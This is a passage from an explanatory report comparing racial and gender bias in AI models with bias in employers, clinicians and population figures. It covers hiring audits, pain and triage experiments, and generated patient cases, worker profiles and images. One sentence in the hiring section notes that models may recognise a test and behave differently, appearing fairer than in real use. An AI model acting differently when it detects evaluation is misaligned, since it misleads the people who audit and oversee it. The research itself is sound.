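| Agan and Starr | about 10% | 2.4 points | −0.21 |
| Nunley and others | about 15% | 2.6 points | −0.16 |
| Kline and colleagues | 23.0% | 2.1 points | −0.09 |

The four experiments found nearly the same gap in percentage points. The ratios differ by a factor of more than four, mainly because employers in the later rows contacted a larger share of applicants of both races. Kline and colleagues give this explanation and add that very large firms may also discriminate less than small ones, as a Canadian experiment found.

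### What it adds on gender

Pooled gender gaps are small, and their direction depends on which experiments are included. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, analysed audits from many countries, some dating back to the 1980s. Across 57 studies, being a woman raised callbacks by 1.2 points on average. In the published meta-analysis that Wang and colleagues cite, employers also favoured women, by 4%.

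*Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) pooled 37 US audits with 243,202 applications and found no significant gender gap, in line with Kline and colleagues' results. Devos and colleagues found no clear average gap worldwide either.

It is also unclear whether the preference for women is growing. In the 2021 working version by Lippens and colleagues, women received 14% more positive replies than men in experiments that ended between 2002 and 2010, and almost exactly as many as men in later ones. The difference between the two periods is not significant once outliers are removed. But *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Schaerer and others that found more discrimination against men in mixed and typically male jobs after the global financial crisis. Employers seem to treat men and women about equally on average, with at most a slight advantage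 for women.

The average also hides differences between occupations. Galos and Coppock found that employers tend to favour men in male-dominated occupations, which usually pay better, and women in female-dominated ones. Park and Oh found the same link with an occupation's gender mix in the US, but only White women, not Black women, benefited in female-dominated jobs.

Employers tend to favour men for well-paid, male-dominated jobs. In Wang and colleagues' data, models' preference for women did not clearly depend on how many women work in an occupation, and it was stronger in higher-paid occupations. On average, models favour women somewhat more than employers do, but the difference is probably much larger for well-paid, male-dominated jobs.

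### One model result, several baselines

Wang and colleagues compare their models with people on the log scale. For this purpose they average the results of the 20 post-trained models, which gives +0.088, or a 9% advantage for Black candidates. (Their estimate of 8% comes from pooling all the choices instead.) Their human figure is −0.379, the 32% penalty. The difference is

0.088 − (−0.379) = 0.467, and e^0.467 ≈ 1.60.

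Compared with an equally qualified White candidate, then, a Black candidate does 60% better with the models than with employers.

The audit by Kline and colleagues gives a different human figure:

ln(0.230 / 0.251) ≈ −0.087.

The difference is now 0.088 − (−0.087) = 0.175, and e^0.175 ≈ 1.19, so the Black candidate does only 19% better with the models. Wang and colleagues list this audit in their methods as an alternative benchmark. They also list a meta-analysis by Quillian and others of 24 US experiments, in which White applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants. The table shows all three benchmarks.

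| Human baseline | Employers' log ratio | Models' log ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published meta-analysis, many countries | −0.38 | +0.09 | 0.47 |
| Quillian and others, US experiments | −0.31 | +0.09 | 0.40 |
| Kline and colleagues, large US employers | −0.09 | +0.09 | 0.18 |

The models' bias runs in the opposite direction to employers' whichever baseline is used, because all three sets of employers favour White applicants. The choice of baseline does change the relative size of the two biases. Employers are more than four times as biased as the models under the first baseline, and equally biased under the last.

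The last baseline is the most relevant for models that might screen applicants at large US companies. It is recent, it covers these employers, and one team collected it using one method. But it covers only entry-level jobs, while Wang and colleagues tested 177 occupations at every level. It also leaves out smaller employers, which may discriminate more.

The comparison for gender depends just as much on which human experiments are used. The models' average preference for women is +0.123. Employers in the experiments from 2002 to 2010 had almost the same preference, about +0.135, while those in later experiments had none.

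Both comparisons also set the models' forced choices against employers who could contact both applicants or neither. Counting only the cases in which an employer would contact exactly one of two applicants puts the two on a common footing. If the decisions are independent, the chances from the audit by Kline and colleagues are

only the Black applicant: 0.230 × (1 − 0.251) ≈ 0.172,

only the White applicant: 0.251 × (1 − 0.230) ≈ 0.193.

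The Black applicant therefore wins about 47 of every 100 such cases, compared with about 52 of every 100 forced choices by the models. With the 32% penalty, the Black applicant would win about 40.

### Points, ratios and odds

GPT-3.5-turbo, the 2023 model, favoured White-sounding names, as employers did, so it shows how much the scale matters. Gao and colleagues compared its gap of 2.12 points with a human gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation, but the main estimate in the original audit is 2.1 points. Nearly every job in that audit received equal numbers of Black-sounding and White-sounding names, so the adjustment should hardly change the gap. The model's gap is therefore about the same as the employers' in points.

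The model's gap and the employers' gap differ on other scales, because the model said yes to 91% of applicants and the employers to 24%. One alternative to the ratio of yes rates is the odds ratio, where the odds are the yes rate divided by the no rate. It treats acceptances and rejections symmetrically. Every gap in the table favours White-sounding names.

| Measure | Large US employers | GPT-3.5-turbo | More biased |
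|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 2.1 | 2.1 | neither |
| Log ratio of yes rates | −0.09 | −0.02 | employers |
| Log ratio of odds | −0.12 | −0.26 | the model |

All three rows are correct. A Black-sounding name lowered an applicant's chance of a yes from the model by about 2% but raised the chance of a rejection by about 25%.

The cleanest comparison is between people and models that accept the same share of applicants, because the same preference produces different gaps at different acceptance rates. The models in Gao and colleagues' racial test accepted between 13% and 91% of applicants. The large US employers accepted 24%, with a gap of 2.1 percentage points. If they had accepted half, the same preference, measured on the odds scale, would have produced a gap of 2.9 points. A researcher who has a model score applicants can set the cutoff so that the model accepts the same share as the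 employers did.

### Where the tasks differ

The human and model tests differ in how they convey race as well as in scale. Employers in these audits inferred race from names, while Wang and colleagues told their models each candidate's race. If recruiters recognised race from only two thirds of the names and treated the other applicants alike, a 2.1-point overall gap would mean a gap of about three points when they did recognise it. Stating race would then widen the human gap, unless it also made recruiters more careful not to discriminate. Models can also fail to infer race from names, as GPT-5.2 usually did in the study by Tonneau and colleagues. Results from name-based audits should therefore be compared with model tests that also convey race through names.

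Employers also had real vacancies to fill. They received complete applications, could interview only a limited number of people, and lost time if they called an unsuitable applicant. Gao and colleagues' models gave a one-word answer about one applicant at a time, with no limit on the number of yes answers. Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps in favour of Black candidates when they made the prompts more realistic. Prompts with little detail may therefore understate how far models differ from employers.

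In his 2025 study, Lippens linked 283 audits to labour market data and found that discrimination against racial and ethnic minorities rises with unemployment in Western Europe. He found no such pattern in North America. A European baseline from a recession may therefore be a poor guide to how employers behave in a boom.

Software may have influenced some of the decisions counted as human. Kline and colleagues applied through companies' hiring websites, where software may have screened some applications first. Gaps varied little between the suppliers of these websites, which suggests that screening software did not cause the differences between firms. A new audit would find it harder to rule out the influence of software, because an employer might use a language model to read the applications.

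The employers did not know about the experiment, whereas models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. This could make models look fairer than they are in use. Participants in a side-by-side study also know they are being tested, so that design may give a fairer comparison, but it could understate bias in both people and models.

Thousands of different people presumably handled the 11,114 jobs in the audit by Kline and colleagues, whereas Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 pairs to each model, which is a single decision-maker. The estimate for each model is therefore very precise, but it is weak evidence about other models, or even about the same model with another prompt. In this respect a model is like one firm in the audit. Across the thirteen newer models in Gao and colleagues' racial test, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, less than half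 the standard deviation across the 108 firms. Models trained on similar text may also share biases, so thirteen models are weaker evidence about models in general than thirteen unrelated firms would be about employers.

### What a sound matched task needs

A matched task that avoids these problems would need to meet the following conditions:

- The people do the job the model would take over, in the same country and occupations and at about the same time.
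- People and models see the same files and company information, with the same cue for race or gender, and answer the same question under the same limit on how many applicants they can accept.
- Both accept a similar share of applicants. If they can't, the researchers report the gap in points, as a ratio and as an odds ratio.
- The files include enough borderline applicants for a small preference to show.
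- The comparison is equally well hidden from both sides.
- The study includes many people and several models, each with more than one prompt. The researchers rerun the models to measure noise and report how much people differ from one another as well as their average.
- The sample is large enough to detect a human gap of about two points, and the analysis tests the difference between the human and model gaps directly. A significant gap in people and a non-significant one in models do not show that the two differ.

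Wang and colleagues tested many models and occupations, but their cue, forced choice and pooled human baseline depart from this standard. Gao and colleagues match the names and type of employer much better, but their models saw far less about each job than employers did, and most were much less selective. The two studies can support the claim that most recent models do not share employers' preference for White applicants in these tests, but neither can establish how much more or less biased the models are.

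## Doctors and models given the same patient cases

Medicine allows some of the closest comparisons between models and people, because models can be given the same patient cases that researchers have used for decades to measure bias in doctors. These experiments also test whether the pattern found in hiring, where employers favour White applicants and most recent models slightly favour Black ones, extends to medicine.

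Recent models rate pain almost identically for Black and White patients, with slightly higher ratings for Black patients. The clinicians in these experiments also show little average racial gap, even though hospital records show a large one. Only a rerun of a 2016 pain experiment gives a reasonably sound comparison of racial bias in clinicians and models, and it took place in March 2024, on models that are now old.

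### One saved answer per patient

For *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* (2023), Kim, Cai and colleagues gave 19 published cases from cardiology, emergency medicine, rheumatology and dermatology to ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard in May 2023. They varied the patient's race, gender and social class, and compared the chatbots' answers with those clinicians had given in the original studies. The original researchers had written the cases so that none of these characteristics should change the standard treatment.

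In one case, clinicians and two chatbots had to decide whether to give thrombolysis, a treatment that dissolves blood clots, to a patient with coronary artery disease. Kim and colleagues report that 52% of clinicians recommended it for Black men and 48% for White men. One chatbot recommended it only for White men. It answered no for Black men, Hispanic men and White women, and gave uncertain answers for Black and Hispanic women. The other chatbot gave no assessment for any of the six patients.

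The first chatbot looks far more biased than the clinicians, but the researchers saved only its first answer for each patient. Suppose a chatbot answers yes with the same probability *p* for all six. The chance that its six answers don't all agree is

1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶.

If a chatbot has the same probability *p* of saying yes for each of the six patients, the chance that its answers are not all the same is 97% when *p* is 0.5 and 47% when *p* is 0.9. An unbiased chatbot would therefore often seem to treat the patients differently. A single yes also doesn't show whether a model says yes half the time or almost always, so it can't be compared with a rate of 52% or 48% among clinicians.

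*The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 45 cases, three times each. Its diagnosis stayed the same in 44 cases, but its judgement of urgency stayed the same in only 36. Three physicians answered the same cases and were about as accurate as GPT-4. But only GPT-4 was given versions that stated the patient's race, so the study can't compare its racial bias with the physicians'.

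The clinicians' thrombolysis figures are also doubtful. They are based on counts of 114 out of 220 and 106 out of 220, but 114 and 106 add up to 220. In another heart case that Kim and colleagues report, 108 physicians saw a Black patient and 112 saw a White one, which also makes 220. The thrombolysis counts may therefore divide a single group of 220 clinicians rather than give two separate rates of recommending treatment. Even if they are separate rates, the gap of 3.6 points in favour of Black men is smaller than its standard error of 4.8 points.

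Clinicians' recommendations differed much more by sex in the acne case. They recommended isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug, for 43% of men but only about a quarter of women. Both chatbots also ranked it first for men but not for women. Unlike in most hiring decisions, sex can be relevant here because isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, so medical caution may explain some of the difference.

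### Pain in hospital records and in an experiment

Pain has no objective test, so doctors judge it from what patients say and how they behave. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of emergency patients with broken limbs in which 74% of White patients received painkillers but only 57% of Black patients did, although both groups reported similar pain. In a study of cancer patients, half of the White patients but only 35% of minority patients received adequate prescriptions. Another study compared patients' pain ratings with their doctors' estimates. The doctors underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of others.

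The evidence on sex is less consistent. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Richard Young and Alice Matthews) cites a study of patients with abdominal pain in which 56% of men and 45% of women received an opioid, despite similar pain scores, but other studies have found different patterns.

Gaps between groups in hospital records can also reflect differences in patients' medical history, insurance or hospital. Experiments remove these differences. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) reports a series of experiments in which people, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain than White people. The paper attributes this to assumptions about status and hardship more than to race itself.

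Hoffman and colleagues tested 222 White medical students and residents. Each read one case about a Black patient and one about a White patient, rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended medication. They also judged 15 statements about biological differences between races. Eleven of these were false, such as the claim that Black people have thicker skin. About half of the trainees thought at least one false statement was at least possibly true, and on average the trainees accepted 12% of the false statements.

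The trainees as a whole showed no racial gap in pain ratings. Those with many false beliefs (one standard deviation above the average) rated the White patient's pain about 0.45 points higher than the Black patient's. Those with few (one standard deviation below) rated the Black patient's pain about 0.48 points higher. At the average level of false belief, the gap is

(0.45 − 0.48) / 2 ≈ −0.02 points,

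which means a negligibly higher rating for the Black patient. Treatment followed a different pattern. Trainees with many false beliefs recommended less accurate treatment for the Black patient, while those with few showed no bias.

A model that rated both patients alike would therefore match the trainees' average but differ from most individual trainees. Similarly, an employer with no gender gap would match the average of the 108 large US firms but differ from a typical firm.

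### The trainees' test given to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro

In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) gave the same cases and statements to two models in March 2024. They created a synthetic twin for each trainee by putting the trainee's age, sex and year of training in the prompt, and ran the prompts 25 times.

| Rater | Median pain rating | False statements accepted |
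|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 8 | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 9% |
| Gemini Pro | 6 | 24% |

Gemini Pro accepted significantly more false statements than the trainees did, and GPT-4 accepted about as many as the trainees. Pain ratings did not differ significantly among the trainees and the two models, or between Black and White patients.

Some accounts of the study misreport this last result. A press release from Rodman's hospital (Mitchell, 2024, *All Too Human*) states that people and models underassessed Black patients' pain "across the board". The paper reports lower ratings for Black patients only in combination with false beliefs.

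That link appears in the paper as an odds ratio of 0.09 for a rating above 7. It probably compares a rater who accepted all 11 false statements with one who accepted none. If so, each extra false belief multiplied the Black patient's odds of a high rating, relative to the White patient's, by

0.09^(1/11) ≈ 0.80,

a reduction of about 20%. The 95% interval runs from 4% to 34%.

Deb and Rodman conclude that this link was the same in models and people, but their published results are weak evidence for that. The analysis pools the models with the original trainees, who were already known to show the link, so they could account for much of the pooled result. The table also shows only whether false beliefs affected each rater's scores in general, not whether they affected the gap between Black and White patients. The general estimate for GPT-4 is too imprecise to be of much use, with an interval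 from 0.00 to 1,313.

A false belief may also affect models and people differently. A model that repeats a myth about skin won't necessarily apply it when it rates a patient's pain. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, a 2023 study of commercial chatbots, found that all of them gave wrong information about racial differences in skin thickness. But GPT-4 correctly answered that Black and White patients have the same pain threshold, and it mentioned the harm done by treating their pain differently.

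Despite these problems, this is the best of the medical comparisons. People and models rated the same patients on the same scale, and the researchers varied the patients' race for both and ran the models repeatedly. Its main limits are that it used only two kinds of case, a kidney stone and a fracture, and that the people were White trainees tested years before the models.

### More urgent care, but compared with whom?

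A much larger study found clear differences in how models treat patients, but they mostly don't resemble the undertreatment in hospital records. In the preprint, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 emergency cases. Nine other models then decided how urgent each case was, which tests to run, whether to admit the patient and whether to order a mental health assessment. They saw each case once without any demographic details and 23 times with a label such as "Black" or "homeless", which makes

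500 cases × 24 versions × 9 models × 4 questions = 432,000 answers.

According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the version published in 2025 expanded this to 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and over 1.7 million answers.

The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The racial effect on urgency was small in the preprint, where models were less than 2 percentage points more likely to call a case urgent when the patient was Black than when the case gave no demographic details. By contrast, GPT-4o recommended mental health assessments 73% more often for homeless patients.

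Omar and colleagues say these results perpetuate existing disparities. For race and urgency, though, the models lean towards more care for Black patients, while hospital records show that Black patients receive less pain treatment. More care isn't always better, since an unnecessary procedure can do harm and an unnecessary mental health assessment can stigmatise. This makes it harder than in hiring to say which group a gap favours.

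The published version compares the models with physicians, but apparently does not compare the models' bias with physicians' bias. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) describes a "physician-derived baseline" and reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups received mental health recommendations six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. The preprint had no such baseline. Two physicians checked 200 of its cases for realism, but they did not answer the questions given to the models.

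Physicians' answers to an unlabelled case can establish what care the patient needs. To measure the physicians' own bias, the researchers would also have had to show them the labelled versions, and neither Mount Sinai nor Healthcare Innovation mentions that they did. The study can therefore show whether models depart from a clinical standard, but not whether they are more biased than doctors.

Comparing a labelled patient with an unlabelled one is also less direct than comparing a Black patient with a White one, because adding any label might change the answer. The preprint's overall bias score ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation can only raise it.

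### Seventeen models and 50 pain cases

In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. The commercial models were fairly small and no longer new, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but they also tested Beam, a large open model from October 2026. The main test used 50 cases from Q-Pain, a set that a clinician wrote to measure bias in pain treatment. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. The prompt either stated the patient's race or signalled it through the patient's name, and the researchers compared every other group with White men on the same case.

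None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. The results for pain ratings are good evidence that any bias is small. The largest difference on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points out of 10, and equivalence tests ruled out gaps much above 0.25 points for every group and model. The gap among trainees with many false beliefs was about twice that limit, so the tests were precise enough to detect a bias as large as theirs.

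The results for opioids are less precise. For some groups and models, the gap in how often the model offered an opioid or chose the higher dose could be as large as 16 points. In an earlier part of the study, which had only six cases, gaps of about 20 points couldn't be ruled out. For comparison, the gap between men and women in the abdominal pain study was 11 points.

The cases also left little room for opioid decisions to differ. The clinician's reference answer in all 50 cases was to offer an opioid at the low dose, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men. A model might treat patients differently when the decision is closer, just as a name can matter more for a borderline job applicant than for a strong one.

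Six differences remained statistically significant under a less strict correction applied within each configuration. All six favoured Black patients over White men, with pain ratings about 0.15 to 0.17 points higher or opioid offers about 10 percentage points more frequent. They appeared only when the prompt stated the patient's race. With race stated, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients', but typically by only 0.03 points.

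The direction matches the hiring results. But the models reversed an average preference among employers, while the trainees in the pain experiment had no such preference. Young and Matthews had no people judge their cases, so their study can't show whether today's doctors would do worse than the models.

Including the patient's own pain rating in the cases could easily mislead auditors. In a pilot that did this, the four models tested repeated the patient's rating in 61% to 100% of their answers. Such a test would find hardly any bias in pain ratings, because the models hardly assess the pain. In a hospital, though, taking patients at their word might be an improvement on physicians who underestimate Black patients' pain, provided that treatment is based on the rating.

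The other problem came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for White men. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of this gap came from patients with that name. Patients with the other name, Todd Walsh, received about the same ratings as everyone else. If the study had used only Greg Baker to represent White men, it might have reported a general bias against them.

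The choice of model affected the recommendations much more than the patient's identity did. For a White man, the share of answers recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

### Why the later results look different

The studies differ greatly in what they asked of clinicians and how often they ran the models.

| Study | Clinicians' role | Did race vary for clinicians too? | Runs of each labelled case |
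|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Had answered the same cases in earlier studies | Yes, in the racial comparisons | One saved answer |
| Ito and colleagues | Three physicians answered the cases | No | One, plus reruns to check consistency |
| Deb and Rodman | 222 trainees had rated the same patients | Yes | 25 |
| Omar and colleagues, preprint | Two physicians checked some cases | No | One per model |
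| Young and Matthews | A clinician wrote the 50 main cases and reference answers | No | Three, for each type of cue |

Only Kim et al. and Deb and Rodman truly compared the models with humans, and only Deb and Rodman ran the models enough times to estimate rates.

Newer models may partly explain why early studies found bias and the recent one did not. The best evidence comes from Q-Pain. Young and Matthews note that its original tests found significant treatment differences between groups defined by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had not been post-trained. Today's post-trained models show no such pattern on nearly the same cases. But the prompts and statistical methods also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

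If models did get better at assessing pain, they seem to have done so mostly before 2025, with little sign of further change since. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI model shows no racial or sex differences in opioid recommendations* describes a test in which GPT-4's and Gemini's opioid recommendations for 480 versions of real cases did not differ by race or sex. Deb and Rodman's two models showed no overall racial gap in 2024 either.

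More of the contrast with Kim and colleagues is statistical, because they collected single answers, which could easily have differed by chance. Asking a model the same question repeatedly solves that problem, but it doesn't replace having many cases. With six cases and no real bias, all six gaps will point the same way about 3% of the time (2 of the 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns). Even the most one-sided result therefore can't be significant once researchers correct for comparing seven groups, so the 50 Q-Pain cases matter more than the thousands of answers to the first six.

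Sample size also helps explain why Omar and colleagues found a racial gap while Young and Matthews recently found no significant one. Omar and colleagues pooled nine models and hundreds of cases, so they could detect a gap of under 2 points. Young and Matthews tested each configuration separately and corrected for many comparisons, so they would probably miss a gap that small in opioid decisions. Both sets of results lean slightly towards more care for Black patients.

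Results also depend on which decision and patient group are studied. Omar and colleagues found the largest differences in mental health assessments, which Young and Matthews didn't test. Leyfman's social media post, *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models*, summarises another study of pain, in which ten models often recommended more or stronger opioids for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients, but also labelled them as high risk. A doctor who saw only the risk label might prescribe less. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on emergency triage and found that they treated men and women differently, more so in some racial groups than in others.

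All these tests keep the rest of the patient's notes the same, but real notes can contain bias. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that nine leading models, like clinicians in an earlier study, recommended less intensive care when the notes used stigmatising language about the patient. If doctors use such language more often about Black patients, a model could recommend less intensive care for those patients even if it treats identical notes alike. The bias would come from the notes, as it came from the recommendation letters in the hiring experiment by Bohren and colleagues, and tests that change only the patient's race would not detect it.

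## What models write and draw, compared with people and with population figures

To study bias in the stories and pictures that models generate, researchers look at who appears across many of them, how often, and how they are portrayed. The narrow definition of bias used for hiring and medical decisions doesn't apply, because a model that invents a patient or draws an engineer has no real person to treat unfairly.

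When asked to describe or draw someone with a particular occupation or disease, models from 2022 to 2025 often produced nearly the same kind of person every time. Most image generators also drew a higher share of men than official statistics show. Whether people would do better is largely unknown, because few researchers have given people the same task.

### Three yardsticks

Researchers compare a model's content with one of three things. Population figures, such as the share of nurses who are women, show whether the content matches reality. Content made by people shows whether the model is more biased than the writers and photographers it might replace. An equal mix of groups is the strictest standard, because any uneven split counts as bias, even one that matches the real workforce.

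Whether a set of generated pictures counts as biased can depend on what it is compared with. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (Gandhi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 pictures of North American eye doctors that four image generators made in September 2024. It also examined 1,000 pictures from search engines, which mostly show what people have put online. Men appeared in 69% of the generated pictures.

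| Yardstick | Share of men | Generated pictures, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 50% | 19 points more men |
| Search-engine pictures | 64% | 5 points more men |
| Canadian eye doctors | 71% | 2 points fewer men |
| US eye doctors | 73% | 4 points fewer men |

The pictures strongly favour men by the first measure and slightly favour women by the last. With 1,000 pictures, the 2-point difference from the Canadian figure could easily be due to chance. The overall share of men is also an average, and the generators differed widely. Grok-2 drew men 84% of the time, which is more than their share of the real workforce, and Firefly drew them only 54% of the time.

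The benchmarks are closer together for race. White people made up 81% of the generated pictures, 74% of the search-engine pictures and 69% of US eye doctors. An equal mix is harder to define for race because someone must first decide which racial groups should have equal shares.

The results also depend on which population is used for comparison. *Generative AI in Medicine* found that pictures of doctors showed too few women in 6 of 19 specialties compared with practising doctors, but in 12 of 19 compared with doctors in training. Similarly, women are about 10% of the heads of Fortune 500 companies but 31% of all US chief executives.

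A model that accurately reflects the workforce can still fail a test for equal numbers of men and women. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested DALL-E 3 and three other generators on 30 professions and judged an even split highly unlikely with any of them. A generator that matched the workforce's gender mix exactly would also fail this test for most jobs.

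Members of the public seem to prefer images that match population figures. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) showed 719 Americans pictures of groups of ten people, with between zero and ten women in each, and asked which mix was appropriate. On average, respondents chose a mix close to what they believed, perhaps wrongly, was the real one, though they leaned somewhat towards equality for chief executives, nurses and terrorists.

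### Patients that models invent

*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of patients invented by a language model. In 2023, the researchers asked GPT-4 to write short patient cases for 18 conditions, as a medical teacher might. For each condition, they ran ten prompts 100 times each and compared the resulting 1,000 patients with published US figures.

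GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in who gets a disease. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black people and in women, but of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 described, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. For diseases that affect men and women about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it was much more likely to describe men.

Instructions didn't fix this. Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group changed little, while asking it to avoid bias led it to overrepresent women and Black patients across all the diseases. The instruction not to discriminate in Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts may have had a similar effect.

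*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025. The models wrote 36,000 cases. For each condition, the researchers subtracted a group's share of real patients from its share of the patients in the model's cases.

| Model | Black patients, median condition | Conditions more than 20 points off for some racial group | Conditions more than 20 points off for gender |
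|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 points too many | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 44 points too many | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 points too many | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

In the median condition, women's share was 27 points too low with o3-mini and 23 points too low with DeepSeek-R1. The comparison with GPT-4 is only approximate, because Docking and colleagues took GPT-4's figures from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the model with their own prompts. Still, the newer models show no sign of improvement on race.

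Chinese models also over-represent men. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that men made up 79% of the patients with high blood pressure that Ernie invented, compared with 42% in national data. Ethnic minorities are about 10% of such patients in China, but they were 20% of those Qwen invented and none of those Baichuan invented.

### How a majority becomes everyone

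Suppose 60% of people with some disease are women. If a model based each case it wrote on a patient picked at random, about 60% of its patients would be women. If it always wrote the most likely case, all of them would be women. No single case would be wrong, so the distortion would show only in a count of the whole set.

The temperature setting can cause some of this, but not much. If a model settles the patient's gender in one word, a temperature of *T* changes the odds to

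new odds = (old odds)^(1/*T*).

Zack and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which turns odds of 60 to 40 into about 64 to 36. They also tried temperatures from 0 to 1 and found little difference. At 0, a model always picks the most likely word, so similar results at 1 suggest that GPT-4's own probabilities were close to 0% or 100%.

A thousand doctors who each wrote one teaching case about sarcoidosis might produce the same kind of set, because each would have good reason to choose a typical patient. But one doctor who wrote a thousand cases in a row would probably notice the repetition and start to vary the patients. A model can't do this when it handles each request separately. Docking and colleagues suggest showing the model its earlier cases, but they haven't tested this.

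Exaggerated majorities don't explain every error. For at least one condition, o3-mini overstated the share of Black patients by 75 percentage points, so the real share was at most 25% and the model's was at least 75%. In a sample of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 justified its choices by noting that a disease was more prevalent in some group, without giving any numbers. It may have confused a higher risk with a larger share of patients. A group that makes up 10% of the population and has twice everyone else's risk accounts for only about 18% of patients.

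Invented workers show both patterns. For *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write over 1.5 million profiles of people in 41 US occupations. They measured variety in gender with entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where *p* is the share of women. An even split scores 1, and an occupation with only one gender scores 0. The real occupations average 0.66, about the score of an 83-to-17 split. The models averaged from 0.15 for Mistral, like a 98-to-2 split, to 0.45 for Gemini, like 91 to 9. In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every single worker the same gender.

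The gender a model favoured in an occupation was usually the real majority, but in 27 of 164 combinations of model and occupation it was the minority. In 20 of those 27, the model favoured women. Women are 23% of US chefs, yet all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that safety training overcorrected, which is also a popular explanation for the hiring results.

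Black workers were underrepresented by about 9 percentage points on average and White workers by about 31, while Hispanic and Asian workers were overrepresented. Gemini's overall racial mix was about as varied as the real one, but it made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. Unlike Black workers, Black patients were overrepresented in the medical cases, so the direction of a model's bias depends on the subject as well as the group.

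Three of the four models typically gave men and women in the same occupation identical salaries, although US men earn more in most of the occupations compared. Equal pay counts as an error when judged against population figures, so accuracy can't be the only test of fairness.

### Pictures of people at work

Image generators also exaggerate male majorities, and often draw men even for occupations where most workers are women. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared US labour statistics with 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, made with four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Software classified the gender of each person, and a researcher who checked 50 pictures agreed with the software on 48.

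| Version | Pictures showing men | Women's average share, compared with the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points too low |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points too low |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points too low |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points too low |

Women make up, on average, almost exactly half of the real workforce across the 20 occupations, so the pictures overall match neither the workforce nor an equal mix. Women are 92% of US hair stylists but 31% of the ones SDXL drew. If SDXL had only exaggerated majorities, it would have drawn nearly all of them as women. The newest version did better in female-dominated jobs but worse for pilots, drawing 98% of them as men. None of the four models is current.

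*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), a wider study that included OpenAI's GPT Image 1, found a milder distortion across 75 professions. The share of men in the pictures closely followed the share in US labour data (a correlation of 0.87), but in stereotypically male jobs it was about 12 percentage points too high. A high correlation means the generators put occupations in roughly the right order, even if the percentages are wrong.

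Recent Midjourney pictures also showed mostly men. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that, when prompts didn't mention gender, Midjourney drew a man in 73.9% of 134 pictures covering 67 occupations. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the role.

Other results don't fit this pattern. *BAFIS* (2026) found no more gender bias in pictures from the image generators it tested than in German labour statistics, and a roughly equal gender split from DALL-E 3, though every generator favoured white skin. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, Google's Imagen drew men as 50.3% of US hospital leaders, compared with about 60% in reality, but it drew too many men as chief nurses (38%, compared with 9% in reality) and too few as chief medical officers (53%, compared with 86%).

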